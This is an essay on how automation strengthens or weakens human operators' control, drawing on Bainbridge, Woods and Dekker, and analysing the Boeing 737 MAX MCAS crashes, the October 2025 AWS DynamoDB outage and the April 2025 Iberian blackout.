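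Woods also offers definitions that an assessor can apply. Saturation occurs when responding to current demands uses up a unit's whole capacity for manoeuvre. The risk of saturation compares the remaining capacity with what ongoing and upcoming demands will require. *The FRAM-IA to Understand and Assess Distributed Cognition and Control* (2025) adds an analysis of interdependence to an existing method for modelling how a system's functions affect one another. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction*, propose a way to describe critical episodes, including communication and control at the interfaces between people and automation. These definitions and methods make the criterion less vague, but they don't show that operators who score well on it keep their systems running better. Nobody seems to have tested the criterion across many teams, as Stanton and colleagues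 did for the control modes.

Operators need to know only the relevant dependencies to meet the criterion, and slack makes many dependencies irrelevant. A coordinator with two free gates, for example, does not have to know why one flight is late. This partly answers another objection, that the criterion demands impossible knowledge because nobody can know every dependency at an airport, let alone in a stock market. The objection is stronger for dependencies that nobody has mapped, like the one between Knight's flag and its old code. Operators cannot list these, so they can only keep enough response in reserve to survive them or be able to stop the process safely. If they can do neither, the criterion implies that they are not in control. Perrow reached a similar conclusion about complex and tightly coupled systems by a different argument. If that conclusion is true of a particular system,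 the fault is in the system rather than the criterion.

The criterion describes an ideal and does not specify where control begins. Control comes in degrees, as the control modes do, but an assessor can draw a line for a particular task. In the fire example, the line falls at minute 25, when the commander first has fewer idle companies than the fire will need before help can arrive. The line moves with the forecast. If the fire needs another company every eight minutes instead of every ten, the commander has to call for help by minute 17. Woods warns that the limits of a system's capacity keep changing and that the people responsible for it easily become overconfident about where those limits are. A prudent commander would therefore call earlier than the calculation suggests. How much earlier depends on how much disruption a needless call would cause. A fire service may lose an hour of one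 company's time, while an airport that holds flights back as a precaution may delay dozens of departures.

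## How automation strengthens or weakens the operator's control

Automation can strengthen operators' control by taking over immediate tasks, which gives them time to think ahead. A fire commander, for example, needs that time when they have to call for help while the crews still seem to be winning. Automation can also weaken control by leaving operators with less practice and less warning, which makes their job harder when something goes wrong.

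### What automation adds

Some processes go wrong too fast for anyone to respond. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gives the example of a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, which can fail within seconds. Such processes need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process. Computers can also take more variables into account than a person and apply more exact criteria.

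Automation has mixed effects on planning. In one simulator study that Bainbridge reviews, pilots with an autopilot reported planning more when the aircraft had an emergency, presumably because they no longer had to steer. They reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, perhaps because the autopilot was already dealing with those conditions. In another study, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot improved control in a simulated cockpit, where there was more to do. In a third study, operators with computer help still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work, and their performance fell.

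Woods and Sarter (1998) accept in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that cockpit automation has brought economic and safety benefits. In official investigation reports from 2000 to 2024, crews of newer generations of aircraft responded appropriately to system failures more often than crews of older ones. This is only a correlation, and crews still had trouble when the failed system was functionally complex. In its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), the American aviation regulator, the FAA, expects further automation to reduce some risks and create others through complex systems and changes in pilots' tasks.

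### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the common design policy of automating whatever is possible and leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. She called the results ironies because they are the opposite of what the designer intended.

Her argument about skill starts from how experts control a process by hand. They make few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may have become a beginner again. But operators usually have to take over because something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal. If the process swings, an operator who is out of practice also can't easily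 tell whether the equipment is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy.

Operators' knowledge of the process also fades without use. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. They also need a picture of its current state, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a computer immediately has no time to do this. She suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire them.

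Even highly motivated people can pay attention to a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, so designers add alarms. Someone then has to notice if an alarm stops working. At FirstEnergy in 2003, nobody noticed for over an hour. When designers install a computer because it decides faster and uses more data than operators can, the operators also can't check its decisions as it makes them. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear why they should be good enough to do that if they were not good enough to make the decisions.

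A designer who tries to remove operators because they seem unreliable still leaves them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection and are likely to be the hard ones, and the designer may have given little thought to helping operators do them. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

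The operator's faded skills matter much less where shutting down is simple and cheap, because the designer can automate the shutdown. An aircraft in flight, however, has to be stabilised rather than shut down. Bainbridge also thought that regular periods of manual control or simulator practice could preserve operators' skills, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

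Later experience in aviation fits much of what Bainbridge predicted. Strauch's retrospective on her paper credits it with anticipating problems that later caused accidents. At a seminar reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, one participant complained that the industry expects pilots to rescue a failing aircraft by hand, yet normally requires them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, part of an online aviation safety reference, describes pilots who feel fully confident only with all the automation on and are therefore reluctant to turn any of it off.

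Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five surprising things their automation might do. Depending on the event, between 19 and 86 per cent gave a complete and correct explanation, and the share fell as the automation became more complex. Pilots with more flying hours or more experience of automation did no better, as one would expect if people learn little about a system by watching it work. But the pilots were explaining events on request, so the results don't show how they would have handled them in flight.

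### Intervening early or late

Under management by exception, subordinates or machines handle routine work and the supervisor steps in only when something unusual happens. The American engineer Frederick Taylor recommended it to factory managers in 1911. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed a similar system for air traffic control. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of one another, and controllers would intervene only when this was not working.

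Dekker and Woods tested the idea in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). They taught four controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher the proposed rules, then asked them to resolve an incident together on a static radar picture. An aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic had lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, just after its crew said they were about to climb. Nobody knew its altitude or whether it would divert to the nearest airport or continue to its home base.

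One controller proposed taking command of all the incoming aircraft, but others objected that suddenly acquiring so many would cause "a mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controllers with messages. Taking over only the leading aircraft would have mixed two kinds of control in the same airspace and might have steered aircraft toward each other. The controllers also considered only issuing a warning, but they could not say what the silent aircraft would do. One suggested that the pilots had a better view of the situation anyway, and the controllers did not agree on any plan.

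Dekker and Woods explain this with three connected choices: when to intervene, with how many aircraft, and how much authority to take back from each. Early on, controllers can't tell which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many of them, which is hard to justify and creates a lot of work. If they wait, they learn which few aircraft are affected, but by then they have very little time to give them detailed instructions.

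A fixed-threshold alarm does not settle when a controller should intervene, because somebody still has to choose the threshold, and the alarm will tend to sound too early or too late. It can detect that two aircraft are converging, but the controller has to judge whether the pilots will deal with it. Experience may not help much either, because a controller who intervenes early cannot find out whether the intervention was necessary. The controller may then start to wait longer, and returns to intervening early after a close call.

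The dilemma is severe only when good evidence arrives too late for the operator to use it, so it is less universal than Dekker and Woods suggest when they say that training cannot erase it. For example, a program might flag 100 possible conflicts ten minutes ahead, 90 of which the pilots would resolve unaided. A controller who acts immediately makes 90 needless interventions. Two minutes ahead, only 12 conflicts remain and 10 of these are real, but a controller who needs four minutes to resolve a conflict is too late. If only 20 remain five minutes ahead, however, the controller can wait until then and resolve all 10 real conflicts with 10 needless interventions.

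The experiment could not determine how often that happens, because it involved four controllers, used rules that did not yet exist and set no time limit. However, other incidents in the same series led to the same three choices. The lack of a time limit also makes the controllers' failure to agree on a response more striking.

### Strong, silent and hard to direct

Researchers call automation strong when it has wide authority to act on its own. They call it silent when it has low observability, meaning operators cannot readily tell what it is doing, why, or what it will do next. They call it hard to direct when it has low directability, meaning operators cannot easily change what it does while it is running.

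None of this causes harm as long as the automation does the right thing. The danger comes from literal-minded machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about in 1950. Woods explains that such a machine cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the actual situation, so it can take an action that would be correct in the modelled situation but is dangerous in the real one. Operators then have to recognise the mismatch and redirect the machine, which is difficult if it is silent and hard to direct. If it is also strong, they may have little time.

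An operator can stay in control of a powerful automated system if they can see what it is doing and stop it. An autopilot has a great deal of authority, but if it displays its target altitude and disconnects at the press of a button, a pilot who disagrees with it can take over in a second or two. A system that doesn't show what it is doing may be only a nuisance if it has little authority. The risk is greatest when a system is powerful, hard to monitor and hard to stop, as one part of the Boeing 737 MAX was.

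### The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, a new version of the older 737.

Boeing had added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It was meant to push the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. It did this by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing had not described MCAS in the flight manual or in pilots' training before the first accident.

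The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees soon after take-off while the right one peaked at 15.3, according to the Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022). Both times, MCAS responded as it should have if the reading had been correct.

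Boeing's safety assessment allowed this design because it rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, for which a probability of one in 100,000 was acceptable. The next category up, "hazardous", required one in 10 million, which usually means using two sensors. The lower rating assumed that pilots would start responding within three seconds and then trim the aircraft, moving the stabiliser back until they no longer had to pull on the control column. Boeing had not told pilots about the function. The Lion Air captain pulled back within two seconds of the first activation but did not consistently trim away the force.

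MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, although Boeing had originally planned a limit of 0.6 degrees. Two full activations would be enough to use all 4.2 degrees of available nose-down travel. If the pilots used the electric trim switches on the control column, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds after they released the switches, so a short correction undid only part of the last movement and allowed another.

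The Lion Air flight data show that MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than the captain did, but he could make up the difference by trimming for longer. He countered 21 activations in a row this way, in a little over five minutes. In one typical exchange, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 6.19 to 4.67 units in 6 seconds, or about 0.25 units a second, and the captain moved it back to 6.27 with 8 seconds of trim, or about 0.2 units a second.

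He then handed control to the first officer. The stabiliser stood at 5.4 units, on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down:

| MCAS activation began | Nose-down movement by MCAS | Nose-up trim by first officer | Lowest stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 units |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 units |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units |

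In less than a minute, MCAS had trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer had trimmed it up for 10. He was also pulling on the column, with a force that reached about 100 pounds before the recording stopped at 23:31:54. Regulations allow no more than 75 pounds, even for a short time. The column moves only the elevators, hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, and they could no longer compensate for a stabiliser so far out of position.

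The pilots could counter MCAS by trimming, but only if whoever was flying knew to keep trimming for long enough. The captain may not have known why his corrections worked, and there is no sign that he explained them when he handed over control.

The faulty sensor also set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The first officer therefore spent much of the flight finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have indicated the cause more directly, but it did not work on this aircraft. The cockpit wheel that turns with the stabiliser did move, but the stick shaker may have drowned out its sound.

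Another crew had flown the same aircraft the night before with the same fault. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand that the stabiliser was moving by itself, then switched off its electric power and completed the flight. Recovery was therefore possible, but understanding the problem took far longer than the few seconds Boeing had allowed for a first response. The crew did not mention the stick shaker or the switches they had used in their written report, so the next crew did not benefit from what they had learned.

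After the first accident, Boeing issued a bulletin directing pilots to the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which was to cut off electric power to the stabiliser and turn it by hand with the wheel. The Ethiopian crew switched off the power about 38 seconds after MCAS first acted. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* shows the next activation as a command with no movement of the stabiliser, so the cutoff worked, but the recovery failed at high speed.

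But the stabiliser was by then at about 2.3 units, well below the neutral position of 4, and the switches had also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. At high speed, the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. With the power restored, the pilots trimmed briefly, and five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser to 1 unit. Within 3.5 seconds the nose dropped from 0.5 degrees above the horizon to 7.8 degrees below it. The recording ended 23 seconds after this last activation began, with the aircraft at 500 knots.

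The engines had stayed near take-off power for most of the flight, which explains much of the aircraft's speed. The order of events does not support accounts that attribute the stuck wheel to the speed of a dive that MCAS had caused, because the aircraft was still climbing just before the last activation and the steep dive came after it.

The American National Transportation Safety Board wanted to give the crew's actions more weight in explaining the crash. It published its comments (NTSB, 2022) after Ethiopia left them out of its final report. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the board proposed that the cause was the MCAS activations combined with the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and management of thrust. The flight data are consistent with this. More trim before the crew cut power to the electric trim, or less thrust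 afterwards, would have made recovery easier. But the faulty sensor made the captain's display show a dangerously low speed and set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall. Pilots who believe they are about to stall have good reason to keep the engines at high power.

The Lion Air pilots had a way to stop MCAS but didn't understand the system well enough to find it. The Ethiopian pilots quickly found the right switches, but then had no workable way to move the stabiliser without reactivating MCAS.

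Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column. These changes make MCAS less likely to activate wrongly and much weaker when it does activate. Boeing also updated its manuals and training, which gives pilots some of the information about the system that they previously lacked.

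### Faults that pass between automated systems

On the Ethiopian flight, the faulty sensor affected other systems before MCAS first acted. Its reading made a computer calculate a minimum safe speed higher than the speed on the captain's display. The autopilot, which the captain had engaged on the third attempt, took this minimum as its target and lowered the nose to accelerate. The aircraft began to descend, and the autopilot disconnected after 32 seconds. The reading probably also weakened the system that damps side-to-side swings, so the aircraft rolled slightly from side to side. The pilots had to deal with several odd behaviours at once, and nothing in the cockpit indicated that a single sensor was causing them.

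In 2025, Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents and found related patterns. They used automation-centred process tracing, in which the analyst follows what the automation did through each event. The analyst looks for mismatches between the people's view of the situation, the machines' model of it and the situation itself, then traces how these mismatches developed and whether anyone resolved them. Unlike in an ordinary search for causes, the analyst also records where automation helped.

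Woods summarises findings that some automated systems counteracted or overruled the crew's attempts to recover, while others hid faults elsewhere. When one system compensates for another's fault, the crew may see nothing unusual until the aircraft is much harder to recover. This is a form of decompensation in which a machine uses up the reserve. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automatic control could hide a failure in this way, and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

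Systems that engineers add to guard against failures can also fail. If they miss a problem, the crew diagnoses it late, and if they raise a false alarm, the crew may take the wrong action. Faults also spread through links between systems that provide information and systems that control the aircraft. An engineer may classify a sensor's output as information for a display, where a pilot can question it, even though another program acts on the same output without checking whether it is correct.

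The study also found that misbehaving automation could speed events up, leaving the crew less time when they had more to work out. Yet crews were central to resolving these problems, largely by changing which automated systems were on and what each was doing. This weakens the argument that automation failures are a reason to remove the operator.

Incident and accident files leave out the faults that automation contains without anyone noticing, and research on software has the same problem. Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 software incident reports for automation-related terms and narrowed the results to 189 relevant reports. People had to intervene to resolve 75 per cent of these incidents. The true share is probably lower, because a fault that automation repairs in a few seconds is seldom reported. Pilots' successes are also easy to miss. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the American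 transport department, found in data from normal flights that pilots regularly deal with failures and malfunctions, most of which presumably never become accidents.

### The dispute over degrees of automation

If automation both helps and harms, a designer might look for the right amount. The engineer Thomas Sheridan drew up a scale of ten levels of automation, which Dekker and Woods reproduce. At level 1, the machine offers no help. At level 5, it carries out its own suggestion if the supervisor approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the supervisor vetoes it in time. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the supervisor. Later researchers combined such levels with stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In this scheme, a system is more automated if it covers later stages or does more within a stage.

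In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better on routine work and, less consistently, had a lower workload, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action.

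For the airport, this would favour a program that predicts which gates will be blocked over one that also picks the new gate. A coordinator who still has to choose must keep thinking about how the gates affect one another, and is better prepared if the program fails. However, the work is slower on all the days when the program doesn't fail.

The human factors researchers Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that results from mostly simplified laboratory tasks would apply to real control rooms. When they tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator, they did not find the predicted trade-off. Professional operators have years of training, work in crews and can check a process through many instruments, so they may be able to cope in ways that students in a laboratory cannot.

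Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The effect concerns what happens when automation that people rely on fails, so a test has to produce such a failure and compare recovery at different degrees of automation. Failing to find an effect is also weak evidence against it unless the experiment was large enough to detect it, and researchers can seldom recruit many licensed crews. The reply defends the hypothesis well but does not answer the original objection. Designers still need a convincing demonstration of the laboratory results in a realistic plant before they can rely on them there.

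The debate has since moved towards what counts as a failure. In many experiments, the automation works perfectly until it suddenly stops or gives a wrong answer. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson argued that this view of failure is too narrow, because real failures often arise from how automated systems interact with one another, the plant and the organisation. MCAS, for instance, ran as Boeing had programmed it, so an experiment in which a single aid stops working would reproduce little of what either 737 MAX crew faced.

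Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, raises a different objection, that many such events are failures to tell the crew what they need to know. He thinks an interface should show the automation's state, its targets, whether it can reach them, how close it is to its limits, whether its data are valid, and how to intervene. A scale of degrees of automation includes none of this. It would place an autopilot with a clear display close to MCAS because both choose and carry out actions, although pilots can supervise the autopilot far more easily.

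The lumberjack effect could still be real under this view, because people may lose track of a process they no longer have to think about, even when the display is excellent. Better information also does not always help. Woods reports a study in which advice from an AI system improved people's performance on some problems and harmed it on others, depending on the problem's difficulty. Explaining the advice did not improve the combined performance of the person and the AI. An experiment to separate these influences would need to vary the degree of automation and its observability independently, and include faults that spread from one system to another.

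## Two failures of 2025 that spread across layers

Faults that spread from one automated system to another caused two large failures in 2025. One disrupted the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October, and the other cut off electricity to Spain and Portugal on 28 April. Investigators have timed the events in both closely enough to compare what operators could see and change, how long they had, and which dependency surprised them.

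### How a database lost its addresses

AWS rents computing to other companies from data centres grouped into regions. The October outage began in its Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database that many customers use and many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns a service's name into the numerical addresses of machines. For DynamoDB, these machines are load balancers, which share incoming requests among many servers. A service of this size has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which must change whenever AWS adds capacity or hardware fails.

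Software does this updating. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a Planner that regularly writes a plan listing which load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. An Enactor puts the latest plan into the directory. AWS ran three independent Enactors in separate groups of data centres so that updates could continue if one failed.

Shortly before midnight, Pacific time, two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

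1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the last one applied, and started working through DynamoDB's various names. Unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans. A second Enactor took the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. Meanwhile the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
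5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

Deleting the active plan at 23:48 removed every address for DynamoDB's main name in the region, so programs that looked it up could no longer connect. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying a later plan, so the software could not repair the damage.

The three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one machine but not against a flaw in how they worked together. If there had been only one Enactor, it could not have overwritten another's work. As Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) notes, technology that AWS had added for reliability contributed to the failure.

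Engineers traced the problem to the DNS records by 00:38. By 01:15 they had made temporary fixes that let some internal services connect again and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored all the records by 02:25, and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes as old copies of the empty record expired.

### Recovery overloads the next layer

The database's recovery set off another failure in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager tracks the physical servers that host them. It holds a lease on each one and confirms the lease with a check every few minutes. The checks need DynamoDB, so they failed from 23:48 and the leases gradually ran out. Virtual servers already running kept working, but AWS could not start new ones on a physical server whose lease had run out.

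When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that its attempts expired before it could finish them, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

An example with invented numbers shows how a working program can get stuck in this way. Suppose the manager renews 100 leases a minute, and a request expires after 5 minutes but stays in the queue while a new one joins behind it. With 400 servers waiting, the manager finishes in 4 minutes. With 2,000 waiting, it renews 500 leases in the first 5 minutes, and then the other 1,500 requests expire together. The manager spends the next 15 minutes on expired requests, and the new ones expire before it reaches them, so it stays fully busy without renewing any more leases. If engineers empty the queue and let in 400 servers at a time, the manager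 can renew the remaining 1,500 leases in 15 minutes.

AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this situation. They tried several remedies, taking care not to cause further problems. At 04:14 they began to limit the rate of incoming work and to restart some of the machines that ran the manager. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 05:28 every physical server had a lease again.

The backlog then moved to another program, Network Manager, which sends each new virtual server the settings it needs to communicate. Network Manager had hours of delayed changes to distribute, and by 06:21 it was falling behind. Customers could start virtual servers, but the servers had no working network connection at first.

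This in turn caused false failures in the health checks for AWS's network load balancers. The health-checking program regularly tests the machines behind this service and removes any that fail. It was bringing new virtual servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines could fail the tests. Machines alternately failed and passed, so the program kept removing them and putting them back. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more working capacity out of service.

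AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 06:52. At 09:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the extra connection errors. They also reduced the load on Network Manager, which caught up by 10:36, and from 11:23 they gradually lifted the limits on starting virtual servers. EC2 was working normally at 13:50, nearly eleven and a half hours after engineers had repaired the original fault. They switched the automatic failover back on at 14:09.

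Other automation added to the engineers' work. Redshift, a data analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. It tried to do this while AWS could not start new virtual servers, so the affected databases waited for replacements and could not answer queries. Engineers stopped this backlog from growing at 06:45, but did not restore the last of the databases until 04:05 the next morning.

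### Oscillations and rising voltage in Spain

The Iberian blackout was a failure of voltage control. A power grid's voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Voltage rises where equipment supplies more reactive power than other equipment absorbs. High-voltage lines supply reactive power when lightly loaded and absorb it when heavily loaded. To lower the voltage, operators can connect shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power) or have generators absorb more.

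In Spain, nuclear, coal, gas and large hydroelectric plants had to adjust their reactive power to hold the voltage near a target. Wind and solar plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to the power they generated. If a solar plant absorbing reactive power halved its output, it also absorbed half as much reactive power, regardless of the voltage.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. Two experts from unaffected operators led the panel. It published its final report on 20 March 2026, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) summarises the findings.

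Half an hour before the blackout, power began to surge back and forth across the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a digest of the final report, describes two episodes of this oscillation. From 12:03 to 12:08, the Iberian grid oscillated at 0.63 cycles a second, which the panel traced to unstable power electronics in part of southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, large areas of the European grid swung against one another at 0.2 cycles a second, a pattern engineers already knew.

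Strong oscillations can split a grid, so the Spanish and French operators followed their agreed protocol for damping them. They reduced Spain's exports, reconnected power lines inside Spain, and set a direct-current link between the countries to carry a fixed amount of power. The oscillations died away.

But these measures also raised the voltage, partly because lower exports and extra lines left each line more lightly loaded. The operators reduced exports by cutting the output of wind and solar plants, which then absorbed less reactive power. They had also disconnected shunt reactors when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and some were still disconnected when the voltage rose again.

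The same operators were pursuing two conflicting aims. Even so, the grid looked healthy at 12:32:00. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the voltage of the main 400-kilovolt (kV) network was below 420 kV and there were no notable oscillations.

### The last 84 seconds

Over the next minute, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American Electric Power Research Institute, puts the power factor of such plants between 0.98 and 1. At 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of power it generates, so a cut of 500 MW would remove up to about 100 units (megavars) of absorption. Smaller plants also reduced output or disconnected, and the rising voltage tripped some rooftop solar panels. Large plants then began to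 disconnect to protect their equipment:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
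| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, is lost |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and tripped more plants. The losses grew at each step, as in a cascade where every failure causes more than one other, and the time between steps fell from 19 seconds to about one.

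The loss of generation also lowered the grid's frequency. Automatic load shedding responds to low frequency by disconnecting customers to match demand to the remaining supply. It worked as designed in both countries, but it could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. EPRI thinks it may have worsened the cascade, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. In Ohio in 2003, disconnecting customers could have helped because the lines were overloaded.

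More than 50 million people lost power. Operators restarted the grid using power from France and Morocco and from plants that can start without outside electricity. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain's grid from local plants failed, and voice communications failed at some generators and local networks. Operators fully restored Portugal's grid at 00:22 and Spain's transmission grid at about 04:00.

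### What the operators could see

| | AWS | Spain and Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Could they see the problem? | Not its cause, for about 50 minutes | Voltage swings all morning, but not which plants were about to trip |
| Could they change it? | Yes, though at first without a procedure or all their tools | Yes in the hours before, but not fast enough at the end |
| How long did they have? | Hours | 22 seconds from the first large trip to the loss of synchronism |
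| Which dependency surprised them? | The recovery of one layer overloaded the next | Cuts in generation raised the voltage and caused more cuts |

At AWS, anyone looking up the database got a normal reply with no addresses in it, so the empty directory record did not look like an error, explained Craig Howard, who works on DynamoDB, in a talk that Kazuya published as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The records also had long random names, which engineers had chosen because only machines were meant to read them, and which slowed down the tired people reading them in the middle of the night. But the record stayed empty while they looked, so what they knew about it did not go out of date.

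Spain's operators had to monitor a grid that was changing quickly. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, mainly of shunt reactors and lines. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link. Programs that warn operators of dangerous conditions typically run every five to fifteen minutes, so after a burst of switching, the latest warning is based on the grid as it was before. Published reports do not document which of these programs the Spanish control room had or what they showed.

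Operators also could not see some of the danger. Neither the national operator nor the local network companies could monitor most rooftop solar panels. Many large plants connect to the 400 kV network through a 220 kV network that other companies own. The transformer between the two adjusts the lower voltage in steps, and it typically waits 10 to 60 seconds before the first step to avoid constant changes. When the voltage on the 400 kV side rises quickly, the voltage on the 220 kV side can therefore become dangerously high while an operator watching the 400 kV network still sees a voltage within limits. EPRI thinks this most likely explains the first disconnections.

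Operators could also expect plants to stay connected up to the voltage the rules required, which was 435 or 440 kV depending on the plant's age. The panel found that some plants' protection tripped at lower voltages, and some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. The operators' model of the grid was therefore wrong, and no display of the current voltage could correct it.

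### What they could change, and how fast

Most of the AWS outage unfolded slowly because parts of the system had slack. Leases took hours to run out, and servers that were already running did not need them. Engineers could also gain time by throttling new work, which made customers wait but let the overloaded programs catch up. The deletion of the addresses was as sudden as any event in the Spanish blackout, and nobody could have intervened. The engineers regained control because the damage then remained stable long enough for them to understand it.

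Spain's grid had spare equipment, but operators had too little time to use it. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected. An operator who counted the remaining 42 per cent, as the fire commander counted idle companies, would have seen a comfortable reserve. But operators had to decide to connect each reactor and then switch it by hand. Even an operator who understood the Granada trip at once would have had only 22 seconds to choose the right reactors and connect them. The panel's simulations show that more reactive power reserve could have prevented the cascade, so Spain needed reserve that could act within seconds.

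The operators had more options earlier. The night before, one of two generators chosen to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable, and the grid operator did not schedule a replacement. That left fewer large generators controlling voltage than on any earlier day of 2025. EPRI also asks why operators did not start hydroelectric plants, which can start quickly and help with both voltage and oscillations.

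In recorded calls between control rooms, the national operator's staff discussed a shortage of generators that could control voltage in the south. They mentioned the merit order, which ranks plants by price, as an obstacle to getting more. They did not discuss whether they could override it, so it is unclear whether they believed they had the authority to fix the shortage. The recordings cover only one set of conversations and came from Endesa, which owns power plants and paid for part of EPRI's review.

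### Dependencies that crossed layers

AWS's engineers presumably knew that server management needed DynamoDB, since they had built it that way. The surprise came when DynamoDB returned and renewing all the expired leases overwhelmed the manager. A map showing only which services need which would have been enough to predict that the leases would expire, but not that renewing them would cause an overload.

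Other links became visible only when they broke. For about an hour and a half, some Redshift customers in every AWS region could not run queries, because Redshift looked up their user groups through Northern Virginia. AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but the program that supplies it with account details began returning invalid responses. The designers had arranged for the website to bypass the program if it failed to respond, but not if it returned an invalid response. Customers could not open a support case for almost three hours.

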